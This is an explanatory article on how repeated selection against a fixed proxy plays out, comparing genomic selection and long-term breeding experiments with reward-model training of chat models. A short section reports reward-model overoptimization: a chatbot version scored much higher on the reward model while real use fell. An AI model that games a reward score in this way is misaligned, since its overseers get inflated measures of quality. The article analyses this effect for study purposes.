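# Repeated Selection Against a Fixed Proxy in Breeding and Machine Learning

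## Targets, proxies and rounds of selection

Breeders select by producing many candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and producing new candidates from those. One pass through these steps is a *round*, which breeders call a generation or a cycle. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do something similar. They generate many answers with a model, keep the highest-scoring ones, train the model on them, and often repeat the procedure with the improved model.

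The *target* is the quality that people want, which in both fields is usually slow or expensive to measure. For a breeder it is mostly the *breeding value* of an animal or plant, which *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines as the expected performance of its offspring. For a language model it may be how good an answer really is. The *proxy* is the score used to choose which candidates to keep. Bulls give no milk, for example, so a dairy breeder can choose them by their sisters' milk yield, as a proxy for what the bulls will pass on to their daughters.

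A proxy agrees only partly with its target. Repeated selection weakens the agreement further, because after a few rounds the candidates no longer resemble the ones on which anyone checked it. Over many rounds of selection on the same proxy, the target might keep improving, level off or get worse.

### Marker scores in breeding

A DNA *marker* is a site in the genome where individuals differ and which a laboratory can read cheaply. It need not affect the trait the breeder cares about. It is useful when it tends to be inherited with a gene that does.

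Geneticists call such an association *linkage disequilibrium*. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, defines variants A and B as being in equilibrium when the share of egg and sperm cells carrying both equals the product of their separate shares. If 50% of these cells carry A and 40% carry B, 20% would carry both by chance. If 30% carry both, reading A gives some information about B. The reshuffling of chromosomes between generations weakens the association. It halves every generation for two sites on different chromosomes but lasts much longer for close neighbours.

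*Genomic selection* uses markers from the whole genome at once. The breeder first assembles a reference population of animals or plants with known DNA and measured traits, then uses it to estimate the effect of every marker. The proxy for a new candidate is the sum of the estimated effects of the variants it carries, so the breeder can score it from a DNA sample alone.

In *Long-term response to genomic selection*, Bastiaansen, Coster and colleagues (2012) simulated a breeder who estimates marker effects once, from a reference population of 500 individuals, and then keeps selecting on them. The simulation let them compare marker scores with true breeding values, which are never known exactly in a real herd. In each of ten generations, they kept the 100 candidates out of 500 with the best marker scores, mated them at random and gave each pair ten offspring. The correlation between marker score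 and true breeding value was about 0.63 at the start. After ten generations it was between 0.12 and 0.16 for most of the simulated traits, and lower still for a trait that depended mainly on three or four genes.

The true breeding values had nevertheless risen by about three to almost four times their original standard deviation, with roughly a quarter of that gain coming from the first generation. The target kept rising, but more and more slowly, while the proxy lost most of its usefulness.

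### Reward models and chatbots

The usual proxy in language-model training is a *reward model*. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, describes how one is trained. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each prompt and answer a single score, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The trained model can then score any number of answers without further human input.

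The simplest way to use it is *best-of-n*, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as a typical range for n. Best-of-n alone doesn't change the model, so every later prompt needs n new answers.

*Distillation* makes the benefit permanent by training a model on the chosen answers until it produces similar ones directly. The next round can start from that model. The term also covers training one model on the outputs of another. Meta's Llama 2 team drew and scored answers only with its largest chat model, then trained the smaller ones on the best answers. The combination of sampling, filtering with a reward model and fine-tuning on the best answers is called rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and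 least documented methods in the field.

A more recent case from Meta shows the reward model ageing. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each development cycle the team drew several answers to real prompts, kept the highest-scoring one if it cleared a threshold, trained on the results, and then optimized further against the reward model with reinforcement learning. The target was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the product, and the team measured it in week-long trials on randomly chosen users. (Whether more engagement is good for the users is a separate matter.)

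Meta did not freeze its reward models. It retrained them as new human comparisons came in. But Nie and colleagues also tested the older versions on later data, which gives a fair idea of how a frozen one would have done:

| Batch of human comparisons | Pairs that the September 2024 reward model ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% |
| October 2024 | 57.2% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% |
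| December 2024 | 57.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A reward model retrained with the December data reached 74.2% on the December batch, so the later pairs were not simply harder to judge. These figures are percentages of pairs, not correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with the 0.63 from the breeding simulation. They also do not isolate the effect of selection, because the users and their prompts changed from month to month.

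Version 12 failed differently. The reward model for user traffic scored its answers above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. In the user trial, the regularity of use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team attributed this to reinforcement learning that had pushed the model into regions where the reward model was unreliable.

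### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a short formula for what one round should achieve. It needs two more terms. *Accuracy* is the correlation between proxy and target among the candidates of a given round. *Selection intensity* is how far the average proxy score of the selected candidates lies above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. The formula is then:

gain per round = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation

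The last factor is the spread of true breeding values among the candidates. In *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019) credit the equation to the animal breeder Jay Lush and divide the gain it gives by the length of a cycle to get the gain per year. Measuring gain per round makes that division unnecessary.

Suppose the selected candidates average i standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. If the target rises linearly with the proxy and their correlation is r, a candidate one standard deviation higher on the proxy will be, on average, r standard deviations higher on the target. The selected group is therefore i × r genetic standard deviations above the average candidate on the target, and its offspring inherit, on average, the mean breeding value of their parents.

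Suppose a trait's breeding values have a standard deviation of 10 units. Keeping the top 20% of a large, normally distributed group gives a selection intensity of 1.40, according to the table in Walsh's lectures. With an accuracy of 0.60, one round of selection yields 1.40 × 0.60 × 10 = 8.4 units. With an accuracy of 0.15, it yields 2.1. If nothing else changes, ten rounds yield 84 units when accuracy stays at 0.60, but 52.5 when it falls in equal steps from 0.60 in the first round to 0.15 in the last.

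The formula predicts the gain in the first generation of the breeding simulation well. Bastiaansen and colleagues also kept one candidate in five, so an accuracy of 0.63 should give a gain of 1.40 × 0.63, or 0.88 genetic standard deviations. When all 500 reference individuals came from the starting generation, the simulated gains ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the trait and the estimation method.

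Harsher selection can't easily make up for poor accuracy. Choosing 10 candidates out of 1,000 instead of 10 out of 100 raises the intensity from 1.755 to 2.665. As Cobb and colleagues point out, ten times as many candidates yield 52% more gain. A fall in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.15 cuts the gain by three quarters.

Two of the assumptions matter for repeated selection. One is that the accuracy and genetic spread in the formula are those of the current candidates. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* treats the response to a single generation of selection as reasonably predictable and the response after many as much less so, because selection alters the genetic variance. Reusing the starting values for ten rounds will therefore probably overestimate the response. The other assumption is that the relationship between proxy and target is linear. A proxy can correlate well with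 the target across all candidates but have no correlation, or a negative one, among the highest scorers, which are the candidates that selection keeps.

### A criterion measured afresh and a prediction learned once

People call a selection criterion "fixed" in two different situations. In one, the criterion stays the same but each new candidate is measured directly. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews a programme at the University of Illinois in which breeders selected maize for kernel oil content for about a century, measuring the oil in new ears every generation.

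A breeder using frozen marker effects also collects new DNA data from every candidate, but the weights that turn the DNA into a score stay fixed. Those weights reflect which markers were associated with which genes in the reference population. When a marker is no longer associated with its gene, it still counts toward the score, so the learned prediction can become outdated. The oil measurement doesn't have this problem because it reflects the effect of whatever genes the plant now carries.

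The accuracy of a fresh measurement can also fall, but for a different reason. When breeders select on the measured trait itself, accuracy equals the square root of *heritability*, the share of the observed variance that comes from breeding values. An accuracy of 0.60 means a heritability of 0.36. If selection then removes half of the genetic variance while the variance due to soil and weather stays the same, heritability drops to about 0.22 and accuracy to 0.47. The measurement is as precise as before, but there is less genetic variation to detect. Re-estimation would not help here, though it might help a great deal with a stale marker score.

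A proxy remains distinct from the target even when it is measured again in every round. Breeders can weigh the milk of a bull's sister in every generation, but her record will still predict his breeding value with only half the accuracy that an animal's own record would have.

Language-model training has the same division. Running tests on a new program, or asking people to compare the latest answers, measures the current candidates. A reward model instead scores them with weights learned from judgements of earlier answers. It is a *frozen evaluator* if nobody updates those weights between rounds, and *retraining* means estimating them again from new measurements of the target. *Llama 2* warns that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on the answers of an improved chat model, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning.

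### Three curves

To see what repeated selection is doing, one has to follow the average proxy score, the average target and the accuracy separately, round by round. The first of these is the easiest to plot and the least informative. In the example above, a well-calibrated marker score with an accuracy of 0.60 would have a standard deviation of 6 units, so keeping the top 20% raises the average score by 1.40 × 6 = 8.4 units, exactly the true gain. Now let the accuracy fall while the spread of the scores and of the true values stays the same:

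| Accuracy in the round | Rise in proxy score | Change in target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8.4 | +8.4 |
| 0.15 | 8.4 | +2.1 |
| 0 | 8.4 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 8.4 | −1.4 |

The proxy column never changes, so a breeder who looked only at marker scores would judge all ten rounds equally successful, whatever was happening to the animals.

The target column contains the three possible outcomes. The equation predicts *continued gain*, even if small, as long as accuracy stays above zero and variation remains, and the breeding simulation produced this outcome over its ten generations. A *plateau* means that further rounds no longer change the target appreciably, and a *decline* means that they make it worse. The equation predicts a decline only when accuracy is negative, meaning that higher-scoring candidates are worse on average. A decline can also have causes outside the equation, such as reduced fertility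 in animals with extreme values of the selected trait. Machine-learning researchers speak of *overoptimization* when the score keeps rising and true quality starts to fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a frequent result of optimizing against a fixed reward model.

A plateau in target performance can have more than one cause. *Ask to Distill* (2026) reports three rounds in which a small model learned to write code from a larger, fixed teacher, with new practice questions for each round. This is distillation without a selection step, but it shows a clear plateau. The average score on coding tests rose from 29.0% to 40.5% in the first round, then to 40.8% and 41.0%, taking the best result observed within each round. The teacher's guidance may no longer suit the improved student, or the student may have already learned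 most of what this teacher can give it. In the terms of the breeder's equation, either the accuracy or the usable variation has run out. The target curve looks the same in both cases, but a new evaluator would help only in the first.

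## Long experiments that measured the trait afresh each generation

In some experiments, breeders measure the selected trait itself in every generation, so the selection criterion can't go out of date. These experiments show how far repeated selection can take a population under that condition. Four of them, on maize, fruit flies, mice and chickens, have each run for more than fifty generations. In all four, the proxy is the trait as measured in each plant or animal, and the target is its breeding value for that trait. The next generation's average shows whether the target has moved.

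### Maize at Illinois

C.G. Hopkins began the Illinois experiment in 1896 with Burr's White, an open-pollinated maize variety. He founded four strains from it, one each to be selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. According to *From Means to QTL*, the breeders analysed individual ears and for most of the experiment kept about one in five, most recently 12 out of 60. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein.

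The high-oil strain rose from 47 to 224 grams of oil per kilogram of kernel over 100 generations. It gained 2.2 g/kg per generation over the first nine generations and still gained 1.6 g/kg per generation between generations 59 and 100. Neither high strain had reached a limit. Dudley considers the total progress much larger than anyone would ordinarily expect from the variation in the starting population.

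The low-oil strain began at nearly the same pace, losing 2.1 g/kg per generation. But between generations 59 and 88 its average change was 0.1 g/kg, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and neither low strain made any progress after generation 76. Oil content can't fall below zero, and a Macmillan biology textbook reports that the low-oil strain came so close to zero that the breeders could no longer measure the oil accurately and stopped selecting.

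Accuracy fell greatly in the high-oil strain, even though the gains were steady. Dudley reports a *realized heritability* (the gain in the offspring divided by the chosen parents' margin over the average) of 0.50 in the first nine generations and 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Accuracy here is the square root of heritability, so it must have fallen from about 0.7 to about 0.3.

The gain held up because the ears had come to vary much more. At a realized heritability of 0.50, a gain of 2.2 g/kg means the chosen ears contained 4.4 g/kg more oil than the average ear, while at 0.08, a gain of 1.6 g/kg means they contained about 20 g/kg more. This comparison is rough because the periods behind the two later figures, 1.6 and 0.08, don't match exactly. A 1929 analysis had already found that the spread among ears was growing in the high strains and shrinking in the low ones.

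A wet or dry summer also changes the composition of maize, so yearly averages alone are not fully reliable. To check them, the breeders grew older and newer generations side by side. At generation 90, such trials covering the last 20 to 25 generations showed about the same progress as the yearly averages. Nobody can check the early decades this way, because no seed of the main strains from before generation 65 was available.

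The high-protein strain began improving faster in generation 53 because the breeders started adding nitrogen fertilizer, not because of the selection rule. The gain rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg of protein per generation.

After 48 generations the breeders also selected part of each strain in the opposite direction to test whether the strains had used up their genetic variation, since a population without any can't respond in either direction. After two generations the reversed high-oil, high-protein and low-protein strains seemed to be moving back, while the reversed low-oil strain had hardly changed. By generations 19 to 22 of reverse selection, all four had changed significantly. After seven generations of reverse selection, the breeders also began selecting part of the reversed high-oil strain for high oil again, and its oil content rose. None of the strains had therefore run out of variation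 at generation 48, including the low-oil strain that later stopped responding.

Direct estimates agree with this. Dudley and a colleague found significant genetic variance in all four strains at generation 65, though less in the low strains than in the high ones. They found no significant change in the variance of the two high strains between generations 69 and 98. This is surprising because each strain was grown from only a dozen or so ears each year. By generation 70, the calculated inbreeding had passed 0.8 in every strain, on a scale where 1 means that each plant carries two identical copies of every gene.

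Each direction of selection had only one strain, so the experiment has no replicates. A second high-oil strain from the same seed might have levelled off after forty generations, and nobody can tell how much of the difference between the curves is due to chance. The reversed strains make up for this only a little, because they descend from the same four populations.

### Six lines of fruit flies

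*Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations* (Yoo, 1980) describes six replicate lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, all from one outbred strain and all selected for more bristles on the abdomen. Yoo kept 20% of the flies in each generation, with 50 pairs of parents per line. Selection lasted 86 to 89 generations, and Yoo then maintained the lines for another 32 to 35 generations without selection.

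The lines kept responding to selection for at least 75 generations. On average they gained more than 36 genetic standard deviations, 51 times the gain in the first generation. The first-generation gain must therefore have been about 0.7 standard deviations. Over the whole period of selection, the average gain per generation was about 0.4, nearly 60% of that. No fly in the starting population would have had a breeding value near the final average.

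Few lines progressed smoothly. Yoo calls the pattern "diverse and unpredictable", typically with one or more bursts of faster progress in the later generations. The differences among the six lines grew until about generation 25, stayed level for a while and then grew again as some lines reached a plateau and others did not. A period of slow progress is therefore weak evidence that a population has reached its limit.

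The lines had the same origin, number of parents and selection rule, so chance must account for much of the difference between them. Yoo concluded that many genes can influence bristle number, but that a smaller subset produced the response in any one line.

By the end of selection, most of the lines were also extremely unstable, with highly variable bristle numbers, and they quickly lost much of their gains once Yoo stopped selecting. The lines differed even more from one another after many generations without selection.

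### Mice on running wheels

The High Runner experiment started in 1993, when Theodore Garland and colleagues bought 224 mice of an outbred laboratory strain. After two generations of random mating, they founded eight closed lines of ten breeding pairs each, four to be selected for running and four as controls. In the selected lines, called the High Runner lines, every young mouse gets a running wheel for six days and is scored on the number of revolutions on days five and six. The highest-scoring male and female of each family become parents but are never mated with each other. In the control lines, the researchers choose the parents without regard to running.

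Mice in all eight lines run more in some seasons than in others. Subtracting the control average removes most of these swings and makes the curve much easier to read.

Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, analysed 17,988 mice from the first 31 generations. To test for a plateau, they plotted the total gain of each line against the total selection the researchers had applied to it. They then asked whether one straight line fitted the points better than a rising line that turns flat at some point, with a penalty for the extra complexity of the bent line. The bent line put the end of the gains at these generations:

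| High Runner line | Generation at which gains ended | Plateau, in daily revolutions above the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 6,389 |
| 6 | 18 | 8,353 |
| 7 | 21 | 7,047 |
| 8 | 25 | 7,173 |

The bent line fitted clearly better in lines 3, 6 and 7. In line 8, which had started more slowly, a straight line fitted about equally well, so its plateau was still uncertain at generation 31. With only line 6, the experiment would have shown an early, high limit, but with only line 8 it might have shown none.

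At the plateau, the selected mice ran about 2.5 to 3 times as far as the controls. After more than 100 generations, the difference was still about threefold, according to Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*. The researchers have selected throughout, except during the colony's move from Wisconsin to California and during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

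The plateau is puzzling because neither selection nor genetic variation had disappeared when it began. Careau and colleagues estimated that breeding values accounted for 14% of the variation in running in the selected lines after the plateau began, against 20% in the controls. The chosen parents still ran well above the average of their line. The breeder's equation therefore predicts further improvement, but the realized heritability after the plateau began averaged only 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. A small gain could go undetected in ten or so generations of noisy data, but none has appeared in the decades since.

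Falling fertility doesn't seem to be the reason. Careau and colleagues found no significant decrease in litter size over the 31 generations. Whitehead and colleagues later let 100 pairs from generation 97 breed throughout their lives, and the selected lines did not wean significantly fewer young than the controls. However, these mice had no wheels in their cages and came from the lockdown period, when selection had paused.

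Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, crossed lines 7 and 8 at generation 68, when the variation had probably shrunk further. If each line had lost different useful gene variants by chance, the cross would bring them back together and selection could work again. An earlier experiment on nest building in mice had broken its plateau this way after eight to ten generations. The first hybrid runners beat the average of their parental lines, but their advantage faded, and nine more generations of selection did not take the hybrid line past the old limit.

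Over those generations the heritability of running distance was close to zero in both parental lines and in the hybrids, except in line 7 females, where it was estimated at 0.22. Running speed and running time each remained heritable in some groups, but mice with genes for more of one now tended to have genes for less of the other, so selection on total distance had little heritable variation to act on. Hiramatsu and colleagues caution that they had the resources for only one hybrid line.

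### Different genes at the same plateau

In *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024) tested whether the genes kept changing after the curve flattened. They compared DNA from generation 22, around the start of the plateau, with DNA from generation 61. In both generations, they looked for regions of the genome where the four selected lines differed consistently from the four controls. They found 258 such regions at generation 22 and only 11 at generation 61.

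Under a stricter criterion that required more markers or stronger differences in each region, 13 regions remained at generation 22. Only one of them, on chromosome 14, still distinguished the selected lines at generation 61. Selection was not complete in the 13 regions at generation 22, when about 9% of the variable sites there had become *fixed* in the selected lines, meaning that every sampled mouse in a line carried the same variant. The figure for the controls was about the same.

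The later comparison may have had less statistical power. Hillis and colleagues examined this possibility with simulations, starting with the errors that come from sampling a few mice and reading their DNA imperfectly. They simulated a variant with a true frequency of 40% in one group of lines and 60% in the other. The test detected the difference in 39% of the simulated datasets for generation 22 and 50% of those for generation 61. The laboratory methods should therefore have made differences easier to detect in the later generation.

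Random genetic changes in the lines were a more serious possibility. In a small population the frequency of a variant drifts up or down at random, so the control lines grow apart. If two of them lose a variant and two become fixed for it, a real difference from the selected lines is hard to see. The team therefore simulated 61 generations of the whole experiment 200 times. Half of the simulations included a physical limit on how far a mouse can run.

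In these simulations, about a third of the sites that differed significantly at generation 22 still did so at generation 61. Adding sampling errors to the runs with a ceiling lowered the share to 23%, but in the real mice it was 9%. The simulations also predicted slightly more significant sites at generation 61 than at generation 22, whereas the number of significant regions in the real mice fell sharply. Hillis and colleagues conclude that drift and sampling error are not enough to explain the change. They suggest that the genetic basis of high running kept shifting while the level of running stayed the same, which they call "genetic churn".

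The argument is less secure for the strongest regions. In the simulations, the sites with the largest effects on running were harder to detect at generation 61. Selection had often fixed the favoured variant in the High Runner lines by then, while the controls continued to drift apart. The benchmark of one third is also weak. Only about 4 to 5% of the simulated sites passed the significance test at generation 22, hardly more than before selection began, so most of these probably passed by chance. The model left out interactions between genes and the joint inheritance of neighbouring sites.

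The overlap also depends on the method. An earlier and more sensitive analysis of individual mice from generation 61 found 13 regions, seven of which were detectable at generation 22, several only faintly. Some genetic turnover at the plateau seems likely, but these data don't show how much.

### Heavy and light chickens

Like the maize experiment, the chicken experiment has one line for each direction of selection. Researchers in Virginia started it in 1957 by crossing seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens. Every year they weigh the birds at eight weeks and breed from the heaviest in one line and the lightest in the other, with some restrictions to limit inbreeding.

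*Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports an eightfold difference in weight between the lines after 40 generations and a sixteenfold difference in generation 57. Other papers give figures for the generations in between that are not entirely consistent with these. Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, report a twelvefold difference after 53 generations. Lillie, Honaker and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation*, report a fifteenfold difference after 55, although the average weights they quote imply less than elevenfold.

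The ratio of the two lines' weights is a poor measure of progress here, because small changes in the very light line alter it greatly. The heavy line's weight is more informative. Lillie and colleagues report that it rose from 1,264 g at generation 40 to 1,506 g at generation 55, or about 16 g per generation, while the light line stayed at 142 g. The absolute values need some caution, since *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross* gives the heavy line's weight at generation 40 as 1,522 g.

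Both genetic studies report that the light line has reached a plateau, but Pettersson and colleagues date it to about generation 25 and Lillie and colleagues to about generation 35. By then some of the light birds had disturbed feeding, and hens below 1,000 g could not start laying eggs, so breeders could not get offspring from them to continue the selection.

Much of the response probably came from variants already present in the founders. DNA from the two lines showed that, after 50 generations, they had become fixed for opposite variants in about 100 regions of the genome. New mutations would rarely produce this pattern, because the pattern requires both variants to be available.

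Lillie and colleagues used whole-genome sequencing and found 244 strongly differentiated regions covering 8.1% of the genome at generation 40, and 395 covering 14.2% at generation 55. Not all of these regions affect weight, since small populations also diverge by chance. Researchers have crossed the two lines, followed the descendants for many generations, and so far confirmed 20 independent associations with weight at eight weeks.

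Lillie and colleagues looked at the 104 differentiated regions longer than half a million DNA letters. Only the heavy line was close to fixation in 34 of them, only the light line in 33, and both lines in 37. So in about two thirds of these regions, one of the lines still carried several versions. The light line was close to fixation in almost as many regions as the heavy line, even though its weight had stopped changing long before.

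Pettersson and colleagues also found a likely exception to the rule that the variation was old. In a long stretch of chromosome 1, the heavy line lost nearly all its variation between generations 40 and 50, while the light line didn't change. A branch that split from the heavy line around generation 45, and that nobody had selected since, showed the same change half finished. A variant had therefore begun to spread through the heavy line between generations 40 and 45. Pettersson and colleagues think a new mutation with a strong effect on weight is the simplest explanation, though they can't rule out an old variant that became useful only after the genetic background changed.

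### Common features and differences

| Experiment | Selected lines | Parents per generation | Course of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | One per direction for each trait | About 12 ears in recent generations | High strains still gaining after 100 generations, low strains flat after 76 |
| Fruit flies | Six, all upward | 50 pairs | Gains for at least 75 generations, with late bursts; some lines flat |
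| Mice | Four, all upward, plus four controls | 10 pairs per line | Flat from generations 17 to 25 onward |
| Chickens | One per direction | Effective size of 32 (heavy line) and 38 (light line) | Heavy line still gaining at generation 55, light line flat from about 25 or 35 |

The selected trait moved a long way in every experiment, usually far beyond the range of the starting population. When the response ended, the trait levelled off, and none of the studies, which all measured it afresh each generation, reports a lasting decline while selection continued. In Yoo's flies, the trait fell back only after selection stopped.

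This result holds only for the measured trait. Between generations 65 and 100, the starch content of the high-oil maize fell from 435 to 336 g/kg as the oil content rose. A breeder who wanted both oil and starch would have seen the proxy improve every decade while part of the target got worse, even if the oil measurements were perfectly accurate.

The downward lines in maize and chickens reached a plateau before the upward lines, which is unsurprising because the maize traits can't go below zero and the chickens have to stay large enough to lay. The response to upward selection can also stop, and in the mice it did so much sooner. Small population size alone doesn't explain their early plateau. How quickly a line loses variation by chance depends on its *effective population size*, which was about 35 for each High Runner line. The heavy chickens had about 32 and were still gaining weight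 at generation 55. The mouse researchers also selected within families, which normally slows the response but allows a larger total gain before the limit.

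## Why gains last and what ends them

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated how far selection can change a population that has only its original variation. The limit depends on the effective population size, N, which is the number of parents in an idealized population that loses variation by chance at the same rate. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) gives the total gain in Robertson's theory as 2N times the gain in the first generation, with half of it arriving within 1.4N generations. The theory assumes that selection on each gene is weak and that genes are *additive*, meaning that each copy of a variant adds the same amount to the trait whatever else the individual carries.

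### Robertson's limit

Offspring receive a random half of each parent's genes, so some variants disappear by chance. In a population of effective size N, this removes 1/(2N) of the genetic variance each generation. If breeders select on the trait itself and its total spread stays about the same, accuracy and the genetic standard deviation both fall with the square root of the genetic variance, so the gain shrinks in proportion to that variance.

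With N = 50, each generation therefore yields 99% of the gain of the one before. If the first generation's gain is 1, the gains run 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, and add up to 100, or 2N. Half of that total comes in the first 69 generations, or about 1.4N.

The blogger senecio7 (2016), in *epistasis*, derives a limit on the total gain by following a single gene. A favourable variant with frequency p and a small advantage s becomes more common by about s × p(1 − p) in the first generation. Without selection, its chance of eventually replacing the alternative would be p. Weak selection raises that chance to about p + 2N × s × p(1 − p), so the expected total change is 2N times the first-generation change. Under strong selection the variant is almost certain to take over, but its frequency can't rise above 100%, so the total is less than 2N times the first-generation change. For additive genes, the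 total gain is therefore at most 2N times the first-generation gain. For other genes it can exceed that limit, for example when a favourable variant is rare and has an effect only in two copies.

In *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, Yoo's fruit flies gained 51 times their first generation's response over 88 generations. Each line had 100 parents, so the effective population size, N, could have been about 100 and the ceiling about 200 times the first response. 88 generations are too few to reach that ceiling, and the formula gives 71 times if N was 100, or 63 times if it was only 60. N was probably below 100, because Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding*, found that a few families in similar lines sometimes supplied much of the later genetic variation. Effective size was generally lowest while the flies were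 responding fastest. The observed 51 is reasonably close to the formula's values, although a smooth formula can't account for the late bursts of response or the differences between lines.

High-oil maize has gained more oil than the theory allows. *From Means to QTL* reports inbreeding above 0.8 at generation 70, which implies an N of at most about 22. With an early gain of 2.2 g/kg per generation, the ceiling would be about 97 g/kg of added oil, or 128 if the early gain was one standard error higher. The strain had gained 177 g/kg by generation 100 and was still improving, so it must have had some source of gain that the theory leaves out.

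Mouse lines have tended to stop responding to selection earlier than expected. The High Runner lines, with an effective population size (N) of about 35, could have taken up to 49 generations to make half of their gain, but most had made all of it by generation 25. Roberts found a similar pattern in seven strains selected for high or low body weight. Their effective sizes were between 14 and 20, and most had made half of their response after only about N/2 generations. Roberts concluded that either selection had quickly fixed all the favourable variants or something other than fixation had stopped the response.

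### Early gain against the final limit

If a breeder can measure only 100 candidates per generation, keeping fewer of them raises selection intensity but lowers N. The table shows the gains given by Robertson's formula if N equals the number kept. Gains are in multiples of accuracy times the initial genetic standard deviation.

| Candidates kept out of 100 | Gain in the first generation | Total gain at the limit | Generations to half the limit |
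|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 35 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 56 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 80 | 69 |

For 52 generations, the breeder who keeps ten parents stays ahead of the one who keeps fifty, but then falls behind permanently. The discarded candidates carried variants that would have been useful later, and with only ten parents, chance removes many of the useful variants that remain. Keeping half the candidates gives the highest limit, but few breeders can wait long enough to reach it.

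In *The effects of population size and selection intensity* (1968), Jones, Frankham and Barker tested the theory on bristle number in fruit flies. They selected lines for 50 generations with 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, keeping 10%, 20% or 40% of the flies, and maintained unselected controls. The total response generally rose with the product of population size and selection intensity, as Robertson had predicted. For the same number of flies scored, milder selection gave a larger total response, but scoring more flies had a much larger effect. When they reduced the size of some lines after 16 generations without changing the intensity, those lines immediately fell behind and ended with much less gain.

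The details fitted poorly. Replicate lines often responded differently, especially the smaller ones, and many responded in irregular waves. Jones and colleagues attributed this to a few genes, or combinations of genes, with large effects. Selection on such genes isn't weak, and losing one of them by chance in a small line changes the outcome.

*Long-Term Evaluation of Breeding Scheme Alternatives for Endangered Honeybee Subspecies* (2020) shows the same trade-off in a simulation of 100 years of breeding. Strong selection brought high early gains but used up so much variance that later gains were smaller. Total gain was highest at an intermediate rate of inbreeding, and this best rate was lower in larger populations.

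### Sources of lasting variation

A population can start with a large reserve of hidden variation. Suppose 100 additive genes affect a trait equally and the favourable variant of each has a frequency of 20%. An individual carries two copies of each gene, so it has on average 40 favourable copies out of 200, with a standard deviation of 5.7. An individual with all 200 would be 28 standard deviations above the mean. Such an individual would never turn up in the starting population, but selection could in principle produce one. If the favourable variants had started at 50%, it would be only 14 standard deviations above the mean.

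Dudley's explanation of the Illinois results follows this reasoning. In 1977 Dudley estimated that 54 genes or blocks of genes distinguished the high-oil strain from the low-oil strain, and that the favourable variants had a frequency of 25% in the original maize. After 100 generations, the estimate of that original frequency had fallen to 20%. Both estimates are calculated from the strains' progress and change with it, so they can't test the explanation independently. A study of DNA markers in descendants of a cross between the two strains is better evidence. It found more than fifty regions that affect oil. But the founders' variants could produce the whole gain only if the strain kept them, and a strain grown from a dozen or so ears each year must have lost many by chance.

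Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, can release variation that selection could not easily act on before. If a favourable variant sits close to an unfavourable one, offspring usually inherit both and the effects cancel, until a rare exchange separates them. When researchers crossed high-oil and low-oil maize and then let the descendants mate at random, the additive genetic variance fell significantly, as expected if selection had assembled the high-oil variants on the same chromosomes. This shows that recombination mattered in the Illinois strains, but not how much of the gain depended on it.

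Mutation supplies new variants, which Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, calculated should make little difference for about 20 generations but may then contribute enough to prevent a plateau. The eventual gain per generation is 2N × selection intensity × the genetic variance mutation adds per generation, divided by the standard deviation of the measured trait. For bristle number in fruit flies, mutation adds about 0.1% of the observed variance per generation. With N = 50 and 20% of the flies kept, the gain is 0.14 standard deviations per generation, and doubling the population would double it. Hill considered mutation sufficient to explain the continued response of Yoo's lines but warned that nearly all the data on mutational variance came from fly bristles.

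Selection within inbred lines tests this more directly, because the founders have almost no variation. Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement* (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers selected a highly inbred line of mice for high and low body weight. After 50 generations the two branches differed by about 20% of the mean.

Results from inbred maize are harder to interpret. In *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* (2010), Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues selected for earlier and later flowering in each of two commercial inbred lines. Three of the four resulting populations responded within seven generations. Part of the response came from variation that remained in the seed. One variant, found in only one of 31 tested plants from the seed lot, explained 35% of the variation in a late-flowering population.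 The best-fitting model also included new mutations, but at a higher rate than researchers had reported in any other species. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* (2015), a follow-up over 17 generations, found no evidence of new variants in DNA from the first seven generations. It leaves open whether the missing variation lay in unexamined parts of the genome or came from strong interactions between genes.

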